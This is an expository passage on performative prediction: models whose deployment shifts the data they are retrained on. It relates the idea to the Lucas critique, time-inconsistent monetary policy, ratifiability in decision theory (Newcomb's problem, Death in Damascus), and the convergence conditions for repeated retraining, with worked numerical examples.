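An engineer can often estimate how much reinforcing a bridge would reduce its risk before any work begins, but a bank usually can't predict how borrowers would respond to a credit model it has never used. This difference helps explain why machine learning researchers, facing the same kind of objective, turned first to retraining and stable models. Dmitriy Drusvyatskiy and Lin Xiao's *Stochastic Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2023) has a title from the optimization tradition, but its algorithms are designed to find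 stable points.

### Economic policy and the Lucas critique

By the 1960s, economists were using large statistical models fitted to past data to predict how the economy would respond to untried policies. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this method was unsound because the relationships in the data come partly from decisions that firms and households make based on the policy they expect. If the policy changes, their decisions change too, and the old relationships no longer hold.

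His best-known example was the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Many economists had thought a government could choose any point on the curve. On Lucas's account, inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. If a government aims for high inflation year after year, people come to expect it, and it no longer lowers unemployment. In the terms of performative prediction, the modellers used data from one policy to score all the others, so they were comparing entries in a single row of the bank's table when the choice between policies depends on the diagonal.

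Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that trouble remains even if the government understands all this. One of their examples was building on a flood plain. If people believed the government would never build flood defences there, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are standing, the government's best choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build on the flood plain.

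Their main example was inflation, and a simple version of it has the following form, in percentage points:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation).

The government wants to minimize unemployment² + inflation². Each year it takes the public's expected inflation as given and picks the best inflation rate for that year, which is (5 + expected inflation)/2.

| Inflation the public expects | Inflation the government then chooses | Unemployment | Loss |
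|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

The outcomes in the first two rows can't last, because the public is wrong in both and will revise its expectation upward. At 5% inflation, the public is right, the government has no reason to choose a different rate, and the loss is 50. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation and the public believed it, unemployment would still be 5% but the loss would be only 25. However, if the public expects zero, the government is tempted to choose 2.5%.

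As with two-boxing, each year's choice is best given what is already settled, but the result is worse than if the government had followed a rule fixed in advance. Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should follow rules and give up some discretion.

### A government that keeps re-estimating its model

In Kydland and Prescott's model, the government knows how the economy works. Thomas Sargent, in *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999), studied a government that mistakenly believes in a fixed Phillips curve and leaves expectations out of its model. It re-estimates the curve from recent data, then chooses the inflation rate that looks best on the new estimate. This is close to repeated retraining, with a policy choice after each fit.

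Suppose, in the same equation for unemployment, that inflation has been about zero and the public expects zero. Inflation misses its target by small random amounts, so the government can estimate the curve, and it finds that unemployment is 5 minus inflation. The best inflation rate on that curve is 2.5%. Once the public expects 2.5%, average unemployment is back at 5% and the new estimate is 7.5 minus inflation, which makes 3.75% look best. The estimates keep shifting until the government sets inflation at 5% and estimates that unemployment is 10 minus inflation. The data from this policy fit that curve, so the government has no reason to revise it.

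Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a term from the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. People's beliefs are right about everything they observe under their current actions, but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Here the estimated curve predicts 10% unemployment at zero inflation, but unemployment would be 5% once people had come to expect zero inflation. The government has the wrong model, and more data from its current policy won't correct it.

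Sargent modeled a government that gave more weight to recent data, so its estimates never fully settled. By chance, an unusual run of shocks could then make unemployment look unrelated to inflation. The government would conclude that inflation did not reduce unemployment and cut inflation to near zero, before its estimates gradually drifted back toward their earlier values. Sargent offered this as one possible explanation for the fall in American inflation in the 1980s.

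### Calibrated forecasts for any reaction

The 1954 proofs showed that a correct forecast exists but gave no practical way to find one, and they didn't cover reactions that change discontinuously with the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* addresses both gaps for forecasts that influence outcomes but leave people's features unchanged.

The standard it uses is a form of *calibration*. Forecasts are calibrated if, among all the cases given a 30% forecast, about 30% turn out positive. Perdomo asks for more, using a collection of tests c(x, p), which are functions of a case's features x and its forecast p. For every test in the collection, the average of

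c(x, p) × (y − p)

must be close to zero, where y is the outcome that follows once the forecast is in use. If the only test is the constant 1, this requires just that forecasts and outcomes agree on average, as Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani required. Richer tests check particular groups of people and particular ranges of forecast. For yes-or-no outcomes, passing such tests means that they can't tell the real outcomes from coin tosses made with the forecast probabilities. It would look as if the forecaster had simply predicted well and influenced nothing.

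To find such forecasts, Perdomo uses existing algorithms that stay calibrated against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A population that reacts to forecasts can't make calibration any harder than that opponent can. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed one of these algorithms, K29, in 2005. For each candidate forecast p, it adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), with more weight on similar cases and on forecasts close to p. A positive sum means that forecasts like p have tended to be too low. If the sum is positive at p = 1, the algorithm forecasts 1, and if it is negative at p = 0, it forecasts 0. Otherwise the sum changes sign between 0 and 1, and the algorithm searches for the point where it is zero.

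This applies the crossing argument of 1954 to the forecaster's own record. Because the weights are continuous by design, the argument works even if the world's reaction is discontinuous. After n rounds, Perdomo's method keeps all n forecasting rules and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 tests and a million cases, the error bound is about 0.022 at 99% confidence.

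Randomizing the forecast gets around the jumps, but the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. For the candidate whose supporters stay at home if the poll puts her above 50%, a pollster could toss a coin and announce either 50% or 50.01%. The forecasts would be right on average, since she gets 53% of the vote half the time and 47% the other half, but each one would be about three points off. Someone who checked the two announcements separately would notice the error. The tests don't detect it because they are continuous in p, and so treat two nearly equal forecasts almost identically. Morgenstern's complaint was about individual forecasts, so it still applies in a case like this.

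Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, forecasts that pass a suitable set of tests are performatively stable. Earlier proofs had to assume limits on how sharply the data react to the forecast. But stable forecasts can be of little use, as one of the paper's examples shows. If the forecast is 50% or less, the event's true probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast. If the forecast is above 50%, the true probability is one point lower. Choosing at random, with equal odds, between a forecast of 50% and one just above it passes every continuous test to any desired accuracy, but the expected loss is about 0.25, as high as that of any forecast. A forecast of 0% is off by one point, because the event then happens 1% of the time, but its expected loss is only 0.01.

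A forecast of 100% also has a loss of 0.01, so squared error gives no reason to prefer either of the two optimal forecasts. If the event is a loan default, 1% of borrowers default under one forecast and 99% under the other.

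## Performative stability compared with ratifiability

Performative stability closely resembles ratifiability, a condition from decision theory that Richard Jeffrey introduced in 1983 in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. The first edition had set out evidential decision theory. Newcomb's problem had since convinced Jeffrey that the theory sometimes recommends the wrong act, and he wanted to repair it without bringing in causation. He proposed that agents should choose *ratifiable* acts. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected value under the probabilities the agent would hold once she had finally decided on it. Taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent who has decided on it is nearly sure that the million is there, and she can see that taking both boxes would then get her $1,001,000.

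Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* describes a range of replies to Newcomb's problem. Some evidential theorists take one box, while radical critics hold that only a causal theory can handle every such case. Between them are conservative revisions, compromises like Jeffrey's that aim to recommend both boxes while keeping the theory evidential in spirit.

### The two definitions side by side

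Jeffrey gave his definition in words, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, turned it into a formula. Let K stand for the possible states of the world, described so that the agent's act has no influence on them. In Newcomb's problem there are two, one with the million in the box and one without. Let V(B & K) be the value of doing B when the state is K. Then

U(B given A) = sum over K of P(K given A) × V(B & K)

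is the expected value of act B, computed with the probabilities the agent would hold if she learned that she was going to do A. Act A is ratifiable if

U(A given A) ≥ U(B given A) for every act B.

A model θ is performatively stable if

DPR(θ, θ) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) for every model θ′.

The inequality points the other way because a loss is bad and a value is good. Otherwise the two conditions match term by term.

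| Ratifiability | Performative stability |
|---|---|
| The act A that the agent supposes she has decided on | The deployed model θ |
| A rival act B | A rival model θ′ |
| The probabilities of the states, given A | The data distribution D(θ) |
| The value of B in a state | The loss of θ′ on a case, with its sign reversed |
| U(B given A) | −DPR(θ, θ′) |
| U(A given A) | −PR(θ) |

The last row also connects performative optimality to evidential decision theory. Skyrms points out that U(A given A) is the expected value that agents maximize in Jeffrey's original theory. An evidential decision theorist compares U(A given A) with U(B given B), scoring each act with the probabilities the agent would hold given that act. Similarly, a performatively optimal model has the lowest risk when each model is scored on the data its own deployment would produce. An ordinary causal decision theorist scores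 every act with the agent's current probabilities, just as a single round of retraining scores every model on the current data.

This match follows from the definitions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) draws a closely related comparison for forecasts. It describes a game in which one player chooses the forecast and the other chooses the outcome probabilities. The stable forecasts are the game's Nash equilibria, in which each player's choice is best given the other's. A causal decision theorist could come to see forecasting as a game of this kind. The paper also links stable forecasts to a causal theory of belief that the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined, and optimal forecasts to its evidential counterpart.

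### Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus

Applying the comparison to agents that can randomize requires a precise model of a world that responds to a policy. Bell and colleagues call theirs a *Newcomblike decision process*. Like a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, it has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how the situation changes, a rule for rewards, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. But in a Newcomblike process, both rules depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on the situation and the action taken. The rules also cover actions that the policy never takes, which matters because ratifiability compares what the agent does with what she could have done instead.

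Here the policy is the decision, and the action drawn from it is the act. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes is among the best available, given how the world responds to that policy.

In the small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem described earlier, one-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p, where p is the probability that the policy takes one box. If the predictor has responded to policy p but the agent in fact follows policy p′, she receives

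p′ × 10p + (1 − p′) × (5 + 10p) = 10p + 5(1 − p′).

The two pure policies give these values:

| Policy the predictor responded to | Value of always taking one box | Value of always taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Always one box (p = 1) | 10 | 15 |
| Always both boxes (p = 0) | 0 | 5 |

Taking both boxes is better by 5 in each row, so p = 0 is the only stable policy, with a value of 5. On the diagonal the value is 5 + 5p, so the optimal policy is p = 1, with a value of 10.

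The difference arises because the term 10p depends only on the policy the predictor responded to, while 5(1 − p′) depends only on the policy the agent follows. Within a row, 10p is constant, so an agent who compares policies there maximizes only the smaller term, 5(1 − p′). The lender's penalty fees played the same role as 10p, changing the optimal forecast but not the stable one.

In Death in Damascus the two standards agree. Let d be the probability that the man's policy keeps him in Damascus, and suppose that survival is worth 10. Death goes to Damascus with probability d, so staying there is worth 10(1 − d) and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 10d. The value of the policy is

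d × 10(1 − d) + (1 − d) × 10d = 20d(1 − d).

This is highest at d = 0.5, where it equals 5. There, both cities are worth 5, so the man has no reason to prefer one, and the policy is ratifiable. At d = 0.6, staying is worth 4 and fleeing is worth 6, so he would want to flee more often. No other value of d gives a ratifiable policy.

Bell and colleagues also consider a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo still leaves the man with 5. His best policy is then to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is again the only ratifiable policy. But randomizing doesn't always make the optimal policy ratifiable. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions, and both become worse as the policy departs from an even split. If the agent takes the first action with probability p, that action pays 1 − 100(p − 0.5)² and the second pays exactly 1 less. The optimal policy takes the first action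 50.5% of the time and is worth about 0.5. Because the first action always pays more than the second, the only ratifiable policy takes it every time and is worth −24.

### When a ratifiable policy exists

Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. For a single situation, the proof assigns to each policy the set of policies that do best against the world's response to it. If several actions tie for best, every mixture of them belongs to the set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that assign a set to each point, then guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set and is therefore ratifiable.

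Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the man is more likely to be in, and to Aleppo if the odds are even. If the man's probability d of staying in Damascus is 0.5 or less, Death will be in Aleppo, so he should stay in Damascus for certain, but his policy sends him to Aleppo at least half the time. If d is above 0.5, Death will be in Damascus, so he should never stay there. No policy is therefore ratifiable, although an even split gives him the best chance of surviving. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic in many cases. Someone with a program's source code may be unable to read off its exact probabilities, but they can estimate them by running the program many times, and this estimate changes gradually as the policy does.

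The proof also requires randomized policies. If the man has to pick one city, he has no ratifiable option. Similarly, a bank that has to deploy a single model may have no performatively stable choice, which is one reason researchers in performative prediction have studied random mixtures of models.

The existence of a ratifiable policy does not guarantee that it is a good one. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game with a copy of herself that draws its action from the same policy. Each receives 2 if both choose action a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. Three policies are ratifiable: always a, always b, and a mixture that chooses a with probability 1/3. Under the mixture, each action is worth 2/3, so she has no reason to change it, but no policy in the game has a lower value. Always choosing b is worth only 1, yet it is ratifiable because she would earn nothing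 by switching to a while her copy still chose b.

### Deployment causes the shift in the data

The correspondence depends on treating a data distribution as a decision theorist's state of the world. But D(θ) describes an effect of deploying the model, whereas in Skyrms's definition the agent's act has no influence on the state. The probabilities P(K given A) reflect only the evidence her decision would give her about the state.

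Now suppose that a causal decision theorist runs the bank and knows that the default rate will be 0.06 + 0.4θ. Before she chooses, it is already settled how borrowers would react to each forecast, but the default rate is not. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) explains that the states in David Lewis's version of causal decision theory are "dependency hypotheses", complete accounts of what would cause what. The distribution map is one such hypothesis. Given the map, she deploys the 0% forecast because it leads to the lowest loss.

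Her choice is also ratifiable, because after deciding on 0% she still believes that deploying any other forecast would lead to a higher loss. So if one describes the deployment decision correctly, the ratifiable option is the performatively *optimal* model.

Performative stability describes a learner that treats the data as given, which differs from applying causal decision theory to deployment. A two-boxer is right to think that taking both boxes can't remove the million. But an engineer who expects last year's default rate to continue under a new model is ignoring the model's causal effect on that rate, an error a causal decision theorist would correct.

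Sometimes the data really are fixed before the decision. In Kydland and Prescott's example, the public has already formed its expectations when the government sets inflation. A bank could be in the same position if borrowers arranged their finances months ago around a good guess about its next model. As in Newcomb's problem, the model it deploys would then be evidence of what they had done without having caused it. A causal decision theorist running the bank would switch to whatever model best fitted borrowers' existing behaviour, so she would keep the bank's model only if it were stable. Stability can therefore express sound causal reasoning if people respond to an earlier expectation of the model, or a causal mistake if they respond to the model itself.

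### Different reasons for the same condition

People who want stable models have different aims from people who defend ratifiability. Perdomo and colleagues favor stability for the practical reasons that a stable model doesn't need retraining and that its predictions fit the outcomes that follow from using it, whereas an ordinary model fits only past outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues add that if a forecast can be far from the probability that holds once it is announced, its recipients can't conclude anything useful from it. For example, a bank's investors would be badly misled if they took the optimal forecast of zero defaults at face value.

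The case for ratifiability concerns the agent's own reasoning. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that if an option is rational, then someone who chooses it should be making a rational choice. A theory doesn't really permit an act if it stops permitting it once the agent decides on it.

This argument doesn't apply to the bank. If its manager knows the map and has deployed the 0% forecast, she can look at the 6% default rate without regret. She knows that a 6% forecast would fit these records better, but also that deploying it would change the records. She can avoid the cost of retraining by leaving the model alone.

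Accuracy is a better reason to want stability, but a stable model isn't always accurate. Suppose the bank's software allows only two forecasts, 0% and 20%. Each does better than the other on the data that results from using it, so both are stable, yet both are wrong by six percentage points. A stable model gives accurate probabilities only if the available models can express them. Accuracy also isn't a reason to want a stable *policy* for a self-driving car, because the policy chooses actions and doesn't report probabilities.

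### Disputes over ratifiability as a norm

Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable. Much of the support for the idea came from cases where causal decision theory seemed to give bad advice. Wolfgang Schwarz describes one with a white box and a black box. The agent thinks the white box is equally likely to hold a million dollars or one dollar. Its expected value is $500,000.50, far more than the black box could contain, so causal decision theory recommends opening the white box. But if she chooses it, she learns that a predictor has almost certainly put one dollar there and a thousand in the black box. In the early 1980s, a popular response to such cases was to add ratifiability to causal decision theory as a requirement.

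The requirement is of little help if no option meets it. Skyrms's example is a "mean demon" who predicts the agent's act and makes that act costly:

| | Demon predicted Act 1 | Demon predicted Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | −50 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | −100 |

Whichever act the agent settles on, the other then looks better. Randomizing would help if the demon could foresee only the odds. If she chose Act 1 with probability 2/3, both acts would be worth −33.3, and the mixture would be ratifiable. Skyrms warns that this may not work, because the demon might predict that she will randomize, or even how the coin will land, and there might be a fee for randomizing. Any fee makes the mixture unratifiable. With a fee of 1, the mixture is worth −34.3, while either act on its own is worth −33.3 if the demon's prediction stays the same, so an agent who has decided to randomize would then prefer to choose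 an act directly. The mixture is still much better than committing to Act 1, which would give her −50.

Skyrms also showed that Jeffrey's argument depends heavily on self-knowledge. Suppose an agent knows that when she has finished thinking she will choose the act with the highest expected utility (in the causal sense), and knows how she would break any tie. Then she is already certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem she must therefore be certain from the start that she will take both boxes, so the two decision theories never conflict. No agent facing the mean demon can have this self-knowledge, because no act is ratifiable in that case. Skyrms suggests that an agent who recognizes such a case may as well ignore ratifiability and choose the act with the highest current expected utility.

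Several options can also be ratifiable at once. Skyrms's "nice demon" rewards the agent if it has predicted her act correctly, paying 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, so both acts are ratifiable. If she begins 90% confident that the demon predicted Act 1, the expected value under causal decision theory is 0.9 for Act 1 and 0.2 for Act 2, so she takes Act 1 and receives half of what she could have had. Evidential decision theory recommends Act 2 whichever act she expects to take. Ratifiability doesn't determine which act she should take, just as stability doesn't determine which of several stable models to deploy.

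### The price of advice that doesn't change

Gallow's paper examines what one must give up to avoid the shifting advice of causal decision theory. One of his examples is a choice among three doors. Door P always hides $100, and door X always costs the agent $100. Door Q hides $101 if a perfect predictor foresaw that she would choose X, and nothing otherwise. Under orthodox causal decision theory, an agent who expects to choose X should choose Q. Once she decides on Q, she knows that Q is empty and that she should choose P.

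Retraining can go through the same steps. If a team starts by deploying a bad model, the model that best fits the resulting data may be another one that would perform poorly on the data from its own deployment. In the three-doors case, a second round of reasoning leads to P, which is both ratifiable and the best choice overall.

Gallow calls a decision theory stable if its verdicts don't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each option. This differs from performative stability. Evidential decision theory is stable in Gallow's sense, even though its choices correspond to performatively *optimal* models. A theory based on equilibrium is also stable in this sense. An equilibrium is an assignment of probabilities to acts under which every act with a positive probability has the highest expected value. The theory counts an act as rational if some equilibrium gives it a positive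 probability. In Death in Damascus, the equilibrium is an even split between the two cities, so both are rational choices.

Gallow proves that no plausible theory of this kind can satisfy the *Sure Thing Principle*. Under this principle, if an agent's choice doesn't affect whether an event happens, and two acts would be equally rational if it didn't happen, the agent should compare them by supposing that it does.

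A modified version of Death in Damascus shows how the proof works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Death ignores his appointment book and goes to Aleppo. Otherwise he follows the book, which is right, as before. If Death ignores the book, staying in Damascus is better. If he follows it, the two cities are symmetrical, so staying and going to Aleppo are equally rational. By the Sure Thing Principle, staying is more rational overall.

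The man's chances of survival, given each decision, are:

| Decision he has made | In Damascus | In Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 10% | 90% |
| Flee to Aleppo | 100% | 0% |

The same principle also implies that adding to one row a chance event that would make both cities equally safe can't change which choice is rational, even though it moves the row's two figures closer together. Removing such an event can't change this either, so the first row can go from 10% and 90% to 0% and 100%. This gives the table of the original problem, in which staying and fleeing are equally rational. So staying is both more rational than fleeing and exactly as rational, which is a contradiction.

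The proof also assumes that a risk-neutral agent treats an expected amount like a guaranteed one, and that an agent should not choose an option that is bound to turn out worse than all the alternatives. Gallow thinks both assumptions are hard to reject, so the choice is between steady advice and the Sure Thing Principle. The equilibrium theory gives up the principle. In the modified problem, its equilibrium has a 56% chance of staying and a 44% chance of fleeing, and the theory counts both options as rational.

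Engineers can still aim for stable models despite this result, since their reasons don't depend on a theory of rational choice. But the result makes it harder to argue that stability must be the right standard because ratifiability is.

### Deliberation as a process

Some philosophers have examined more closely how an agent's beliefs change while she deliberates. *The Logic of Decision* allowed agents to assign probabilities to their own acts, so each tentative decision can serve as evidence. Leaning toward an act changes what the agent expects of the world, and therefore how good each act looks to her. She may then lean the other way.

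In Death in Damascus, this process can converge. If the man thinks he is 60% likely to stay, he believes Death will probably be in Damascus, so he becomes less inclined to stay. If he thinks he is 40% likely to stay, he becomes more inclined to stay. With small enough adjustments, he ends up at 50%.

Such a process affects what causal decision theory recommends. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can also bet on whether the prediction was right. The philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a way of applying causal decision theory on which she should take one box if she initially expects a two-box prediction, and both boxes if she initially expects a one-box prediction. The paper objects that if deliberation is a basic part of deciding, her initial expectation shouldn't determine her choice. If she tentatively decides to take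 one box, she comes to expect a one-box prediction, and then taking both looks better. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have proposed ruling out decision rules based on quantities to which the agent lacks "stable access". Causal expected utility is such a quantity in this problem.

Skyrms also modelled deliberation by an *evidential* agent in Newcomb's problem, to test the argument of Eells and Jeffrey that self-knowledge would lead such an agent to take both boxes. Huttegger sets out the model in detail. Let x be the probability the agent gives to taking both boxes. It rises when both boxes have the higher evidential expected value and falls when one box does. With the usual payoffs, one box has the higher value whenever

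P(million given one box) − P(million given both boxes) > 0.001.

Skyrms modeled the effect of self-knowledge by assuming that the gap between the two probabilities shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

Suppose the gap is 3.2x(1 − x), which makes it 0.8 when she is completely undecided. From there she moves toward taking one box until the gap falls to 0.001, at an x of about 0.03%. If x were any lower, taking both boxes would look better and x would rise again, so she stops just short of certainty about taking one box. Taking both boxes is also a stable end point, but with these figures she reaches it only if she starts out at least 99.97% sure of it. So on Skyrms's assumptions, deliberation doesn't reliably lead an evidential agent to take both boxes.

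Huttegger objects to how Skyrms's model ties the gap to certainty. The agent stops at 0.03% because the two acts have equal value there, even though her choice would still be evidence about the million. Huttegger thinks a thorough deliberator would keep examining her own attitudes, so he lets the gap keep shrinking even while she is undecided. She may move toward one box at first, but once the gap drops below 0.001, she moves toward taking both boxes from then on. If the gap keeps closing, she decides to take both boxes whatever her starting point.

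How far this reconciles the two theories depends on the agent. Huttegger says they can still conflict if the agent expects not to be fully effective, meaning that she expects her deliberation not to control what she does. Someone who thinks it is rational to take one box also won't see convergence to two boxes as an improvement, because deliberation leaves the agent with $1,000.

Skyrms noted that an agent who adjusts her probabilities without looking ahead may never reach a decision, and repeated retraining can fail to settle in much the same way. But retraining requires acting at each step. An agent can consider Damascus, then Aleppo, then Damascus again before she travels anywhere. A bank learns how borrowers respond to a model by lending to them under it, so each model it tries on the way to a stable one affects the interest rates borrowers pay and whether they default.

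## When repeated retraining converges, cycles or has no stable point

A team that regularly refits its deployed model to fresh data is practising repeated retraining, whether or not it realizes that the model affects the data. Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data produced by deploying θ:

G(θ) = the θ′ that minimizes DPR(θ, θ′).

The team deploys a first model θ₀, then θ₁ = G(θ₀), then θ₂ = G(θ₁), and so on. A model θ is stable if G(θ) = θ, so once retraining reaches a stable model, it stays there.

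When the bank forecasts a default rate of θ, the actual rate is 0.06 + 0.4θ, and the forecast that best fits the resulting data is that rate. If the bank starts by forecasting 20%, it observes 14% and switches to that, then to 11.6%, then to 10.64%. Each forecast is 40% as far from the stable forecast of 10% as the one before it.

Repeated retraining may never settle, either because no stable model exists or because one exists but retraining doesn't reach it. There can also be a stable model that no known method finds in a reasonable time.

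### Why weak influence makes retraining converge

Perdomo and colleagues proved that a single ratio decides whether retraining is sure to converge:

ρ = εβ/γ.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data change, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. If any two deployed models are a distance d apart, the models refitted to their data are at most ρd apart.

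The proof follows a change in the model through to the next refit. Call the two deployed models θ and θ′.

1. Sensitivity limits the change in the data. The distributions D(θ) and D(θ′) are at most εd apart.
2. Smoothness limits the change in the slope. At any fixed model, the slope of the expected loss differs between the two datasets by at most βεd. The slope at G(θ′) is zero on the data from θ′, because G(θ′) is the best fit there, so on the data from θ it is at most βεd.
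3. Strong convexity limits the change in the best fit. On any dataset, the slope at a distance r from the best model is at least γr. If r is the distance between G(θ) and G(θ′), then γr ≤ βεd, and dividing by γ gives r ≤ ρd.

(The full proof also covers best fits at the edge of the allowed range, where the slope need not be zero.)

If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two different models closer together. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would leave both unchanged and the distance between them wouldn't shrink. Each retraining step is also at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the sequence converges to a stable model. After t rounds, the distance to that model is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance. Mathematicians call this a linear rate because the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

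In the bank's case β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.4, so ρ is 0.4. Starting from 20%, the bank needs 8 rounds to get within a hundredth of a percentage point of the stable forecast. If ρ were 0.99, the same precision could take 688 rounds.

Changing the units doesn't help. If the bank writes its forecasts as percentages instead of fractions, ε falls by a factor of 100, but β/γ rises by the same factor. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that rescaling the parameters always leaves ρ unchanged.

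### Stable models that retraining misses

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge however weak the model's influence is. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome y is always εθ, and the loss is βyθ. If the learner deploys θ = 0.5, the outcome is positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the outcome negative, so the loss is then lowest at θ = 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The only stable model is θ = 0, which is also optimal because the performative risk is εβθ².

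The jumps are so large because the loss is linear in θ, so a small change that flips the sign of its slope moves the minimum from one end of the range to the other. Adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² makes the loss a parabola. Retraining then moves θ to −εβθ/γ, or to the nearest end of the range if that value lies outside it, and converges to 0 if γ exceeds εβ.

A smooth loss is also necessary to guarantee convergence. Perdomo and colleagues give a strongly convex loss whose slope changes abruptly at one point, which makes retraining alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε). The swing widens as ε, the strength of the model's influence on the data, shrinks.

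In the remaining case, the loss is well behaved but the influence is too strong. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a service that forecasts the duration of a car trip from the weather. Its forecasts are self-defeating because a forecast of a quick trip attracts more drivers. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in the sun and rain would add 15, but each minute by which the rainy-day forecast exceeds 30 shortens the actual trip by ε minutes. A forecast of f minutes then leads to a trip of 45 − ε(f − 30) minutes, and with squared error ρ equals ε.

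| ε | Successive forecasts under retraining | Stable forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45, 37.5, 41.3, 39.4, … | 40 |
| 1 | 45, 30, 45, 30, … | 37.5 |
| 2 | 36, 33, 39, 27, 51, … | 35 |

Every row has a stable forecast, and that forecast is exactly right. Retraining converges to it only in the first row. In the second row, retraining alternates between the same two forecasts. In the third, it starts only one minute from the stable forecast but moves further away.

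The service could stop these oscillations by moving only part of the way to each new fit. With ε = 2, moving a quarter of the way takes the forecast from 36 to 35.25 and then to 35.06. But partial steps don't help when a strong influence is self-fulfilling. Suppose the outcome is 1 + 2θ, which makes −1 the stable model. If the learner deploys −0.9, the outcome is −0.8, so any step toward the new fit, however small, moves the model further from −1. This is why gradient descent, which takes partial steps of this kind, can fail for every step size once ρ reaches 1, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved. They also proved that it converges for some step size whenever ρ is below 1 and the stable model isn't at the edge of the allowed range.

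Several learners can also destabilize each other. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies decision makers who all try to predict the same outcome. They can converge to models that are both stable and optimal if they update cautiously, but updating too aggressively can make their forecasts chaotic in the formal mathematical sense.

### When there is no stable model

In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the model is a forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. For instance, θ could be the forecast risk of illness, where doctors treat patients whose risk is 50% or more, the treatment always works, and untreated patients always fall ill. If the forecast is 1, everyone is treated and nobody falls ill, so retraining changes it to 0. Then nobody is treated and everyone falls ill, so retraining changes it back to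 1, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable forecast exists, so no other method could find one. Under squared error, both retrained forecasts have a loss of 1, the worst possible, while the optimal forecast of exactly ½ has a loss of 0.25.

The theorem doesn't apply here because the outcome jumps at ½, so no finite ε limits the map's sensitivity. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* cites evidence of decisions that jump at a cutoff in medicine, education and online search, and describes the usual continuity assumption as "patently false in practice". (A learner who can randomize over models has a way around the problem, as Farina and Perdomo showed.)

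Suppose instead that doctors use slightly different cutoffs, so that the share of patients who fall ill drops steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 45% to 55%. A forecast of 50% is now stable, because half the patients are treated and the other half fall ill. But ρ is 10, so retraining that starts at 51% moves to 40%, then 100%, then 0%, and keeps alternating between 100% and 0%. An analyst who saw only the alternating forecasts couldn't tell this case from the one with a single cutoff.

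More generally, Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the allowed range of models is closed and bounded, and the map's sensitivity is finite, however large. Without the bound, there may be no stable model. If the outcome is 1 + θ, where the forecast θ can be any number, the outcome always exceeds the forecast by 1, so no forecast is stable and each round of retraining raises the forecast by 1. Capping forecasts at 10 makes 10 stable, but only because the learner isn't allowed to forecast the 11 that would occur.

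### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues also tested retraining in the loan simulation. From a public credit dataset, they took the records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. Each record had ten features, such as age and income. Applicants could change three of them: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had.

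The bank predicted default with logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. A penalty on large weights made the loss strongly convex. Applicants wanted a low predicted risk but also wanted to change their features as little as possible. Each applicant therefore shifted each changeable feature by −ε times its weight, where a larger ε meant that features were easier to change. These changes did not affect whether an applicant defaulted.

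Retraining converged in a few rounds at low values of ε and diverged at high values. In a version with only two features, which let the researchers plot the path, retraining oscillated at a high ε.

The theorem's bound turned out to be very conservative. With this loss and penalty, it guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.03, and only one of the values tested, 0.01, met that condition. Gradient descent converged at low values of ε, although none of them met the condition then known to guarantee its convergence. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later used the same simulator with ε = 100, thousands of times the guaranteed limit, and still found the stable model by repeated retraining. The proof has to allow for the worst case at every step, whereas most of the features in the simulation don't respond at all.

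The simulation used real borrowers' records but generated their responses with a formula, so it tests the mathematics but doesn't show how strongly real applicants react.

### Greedy and lazy deployment

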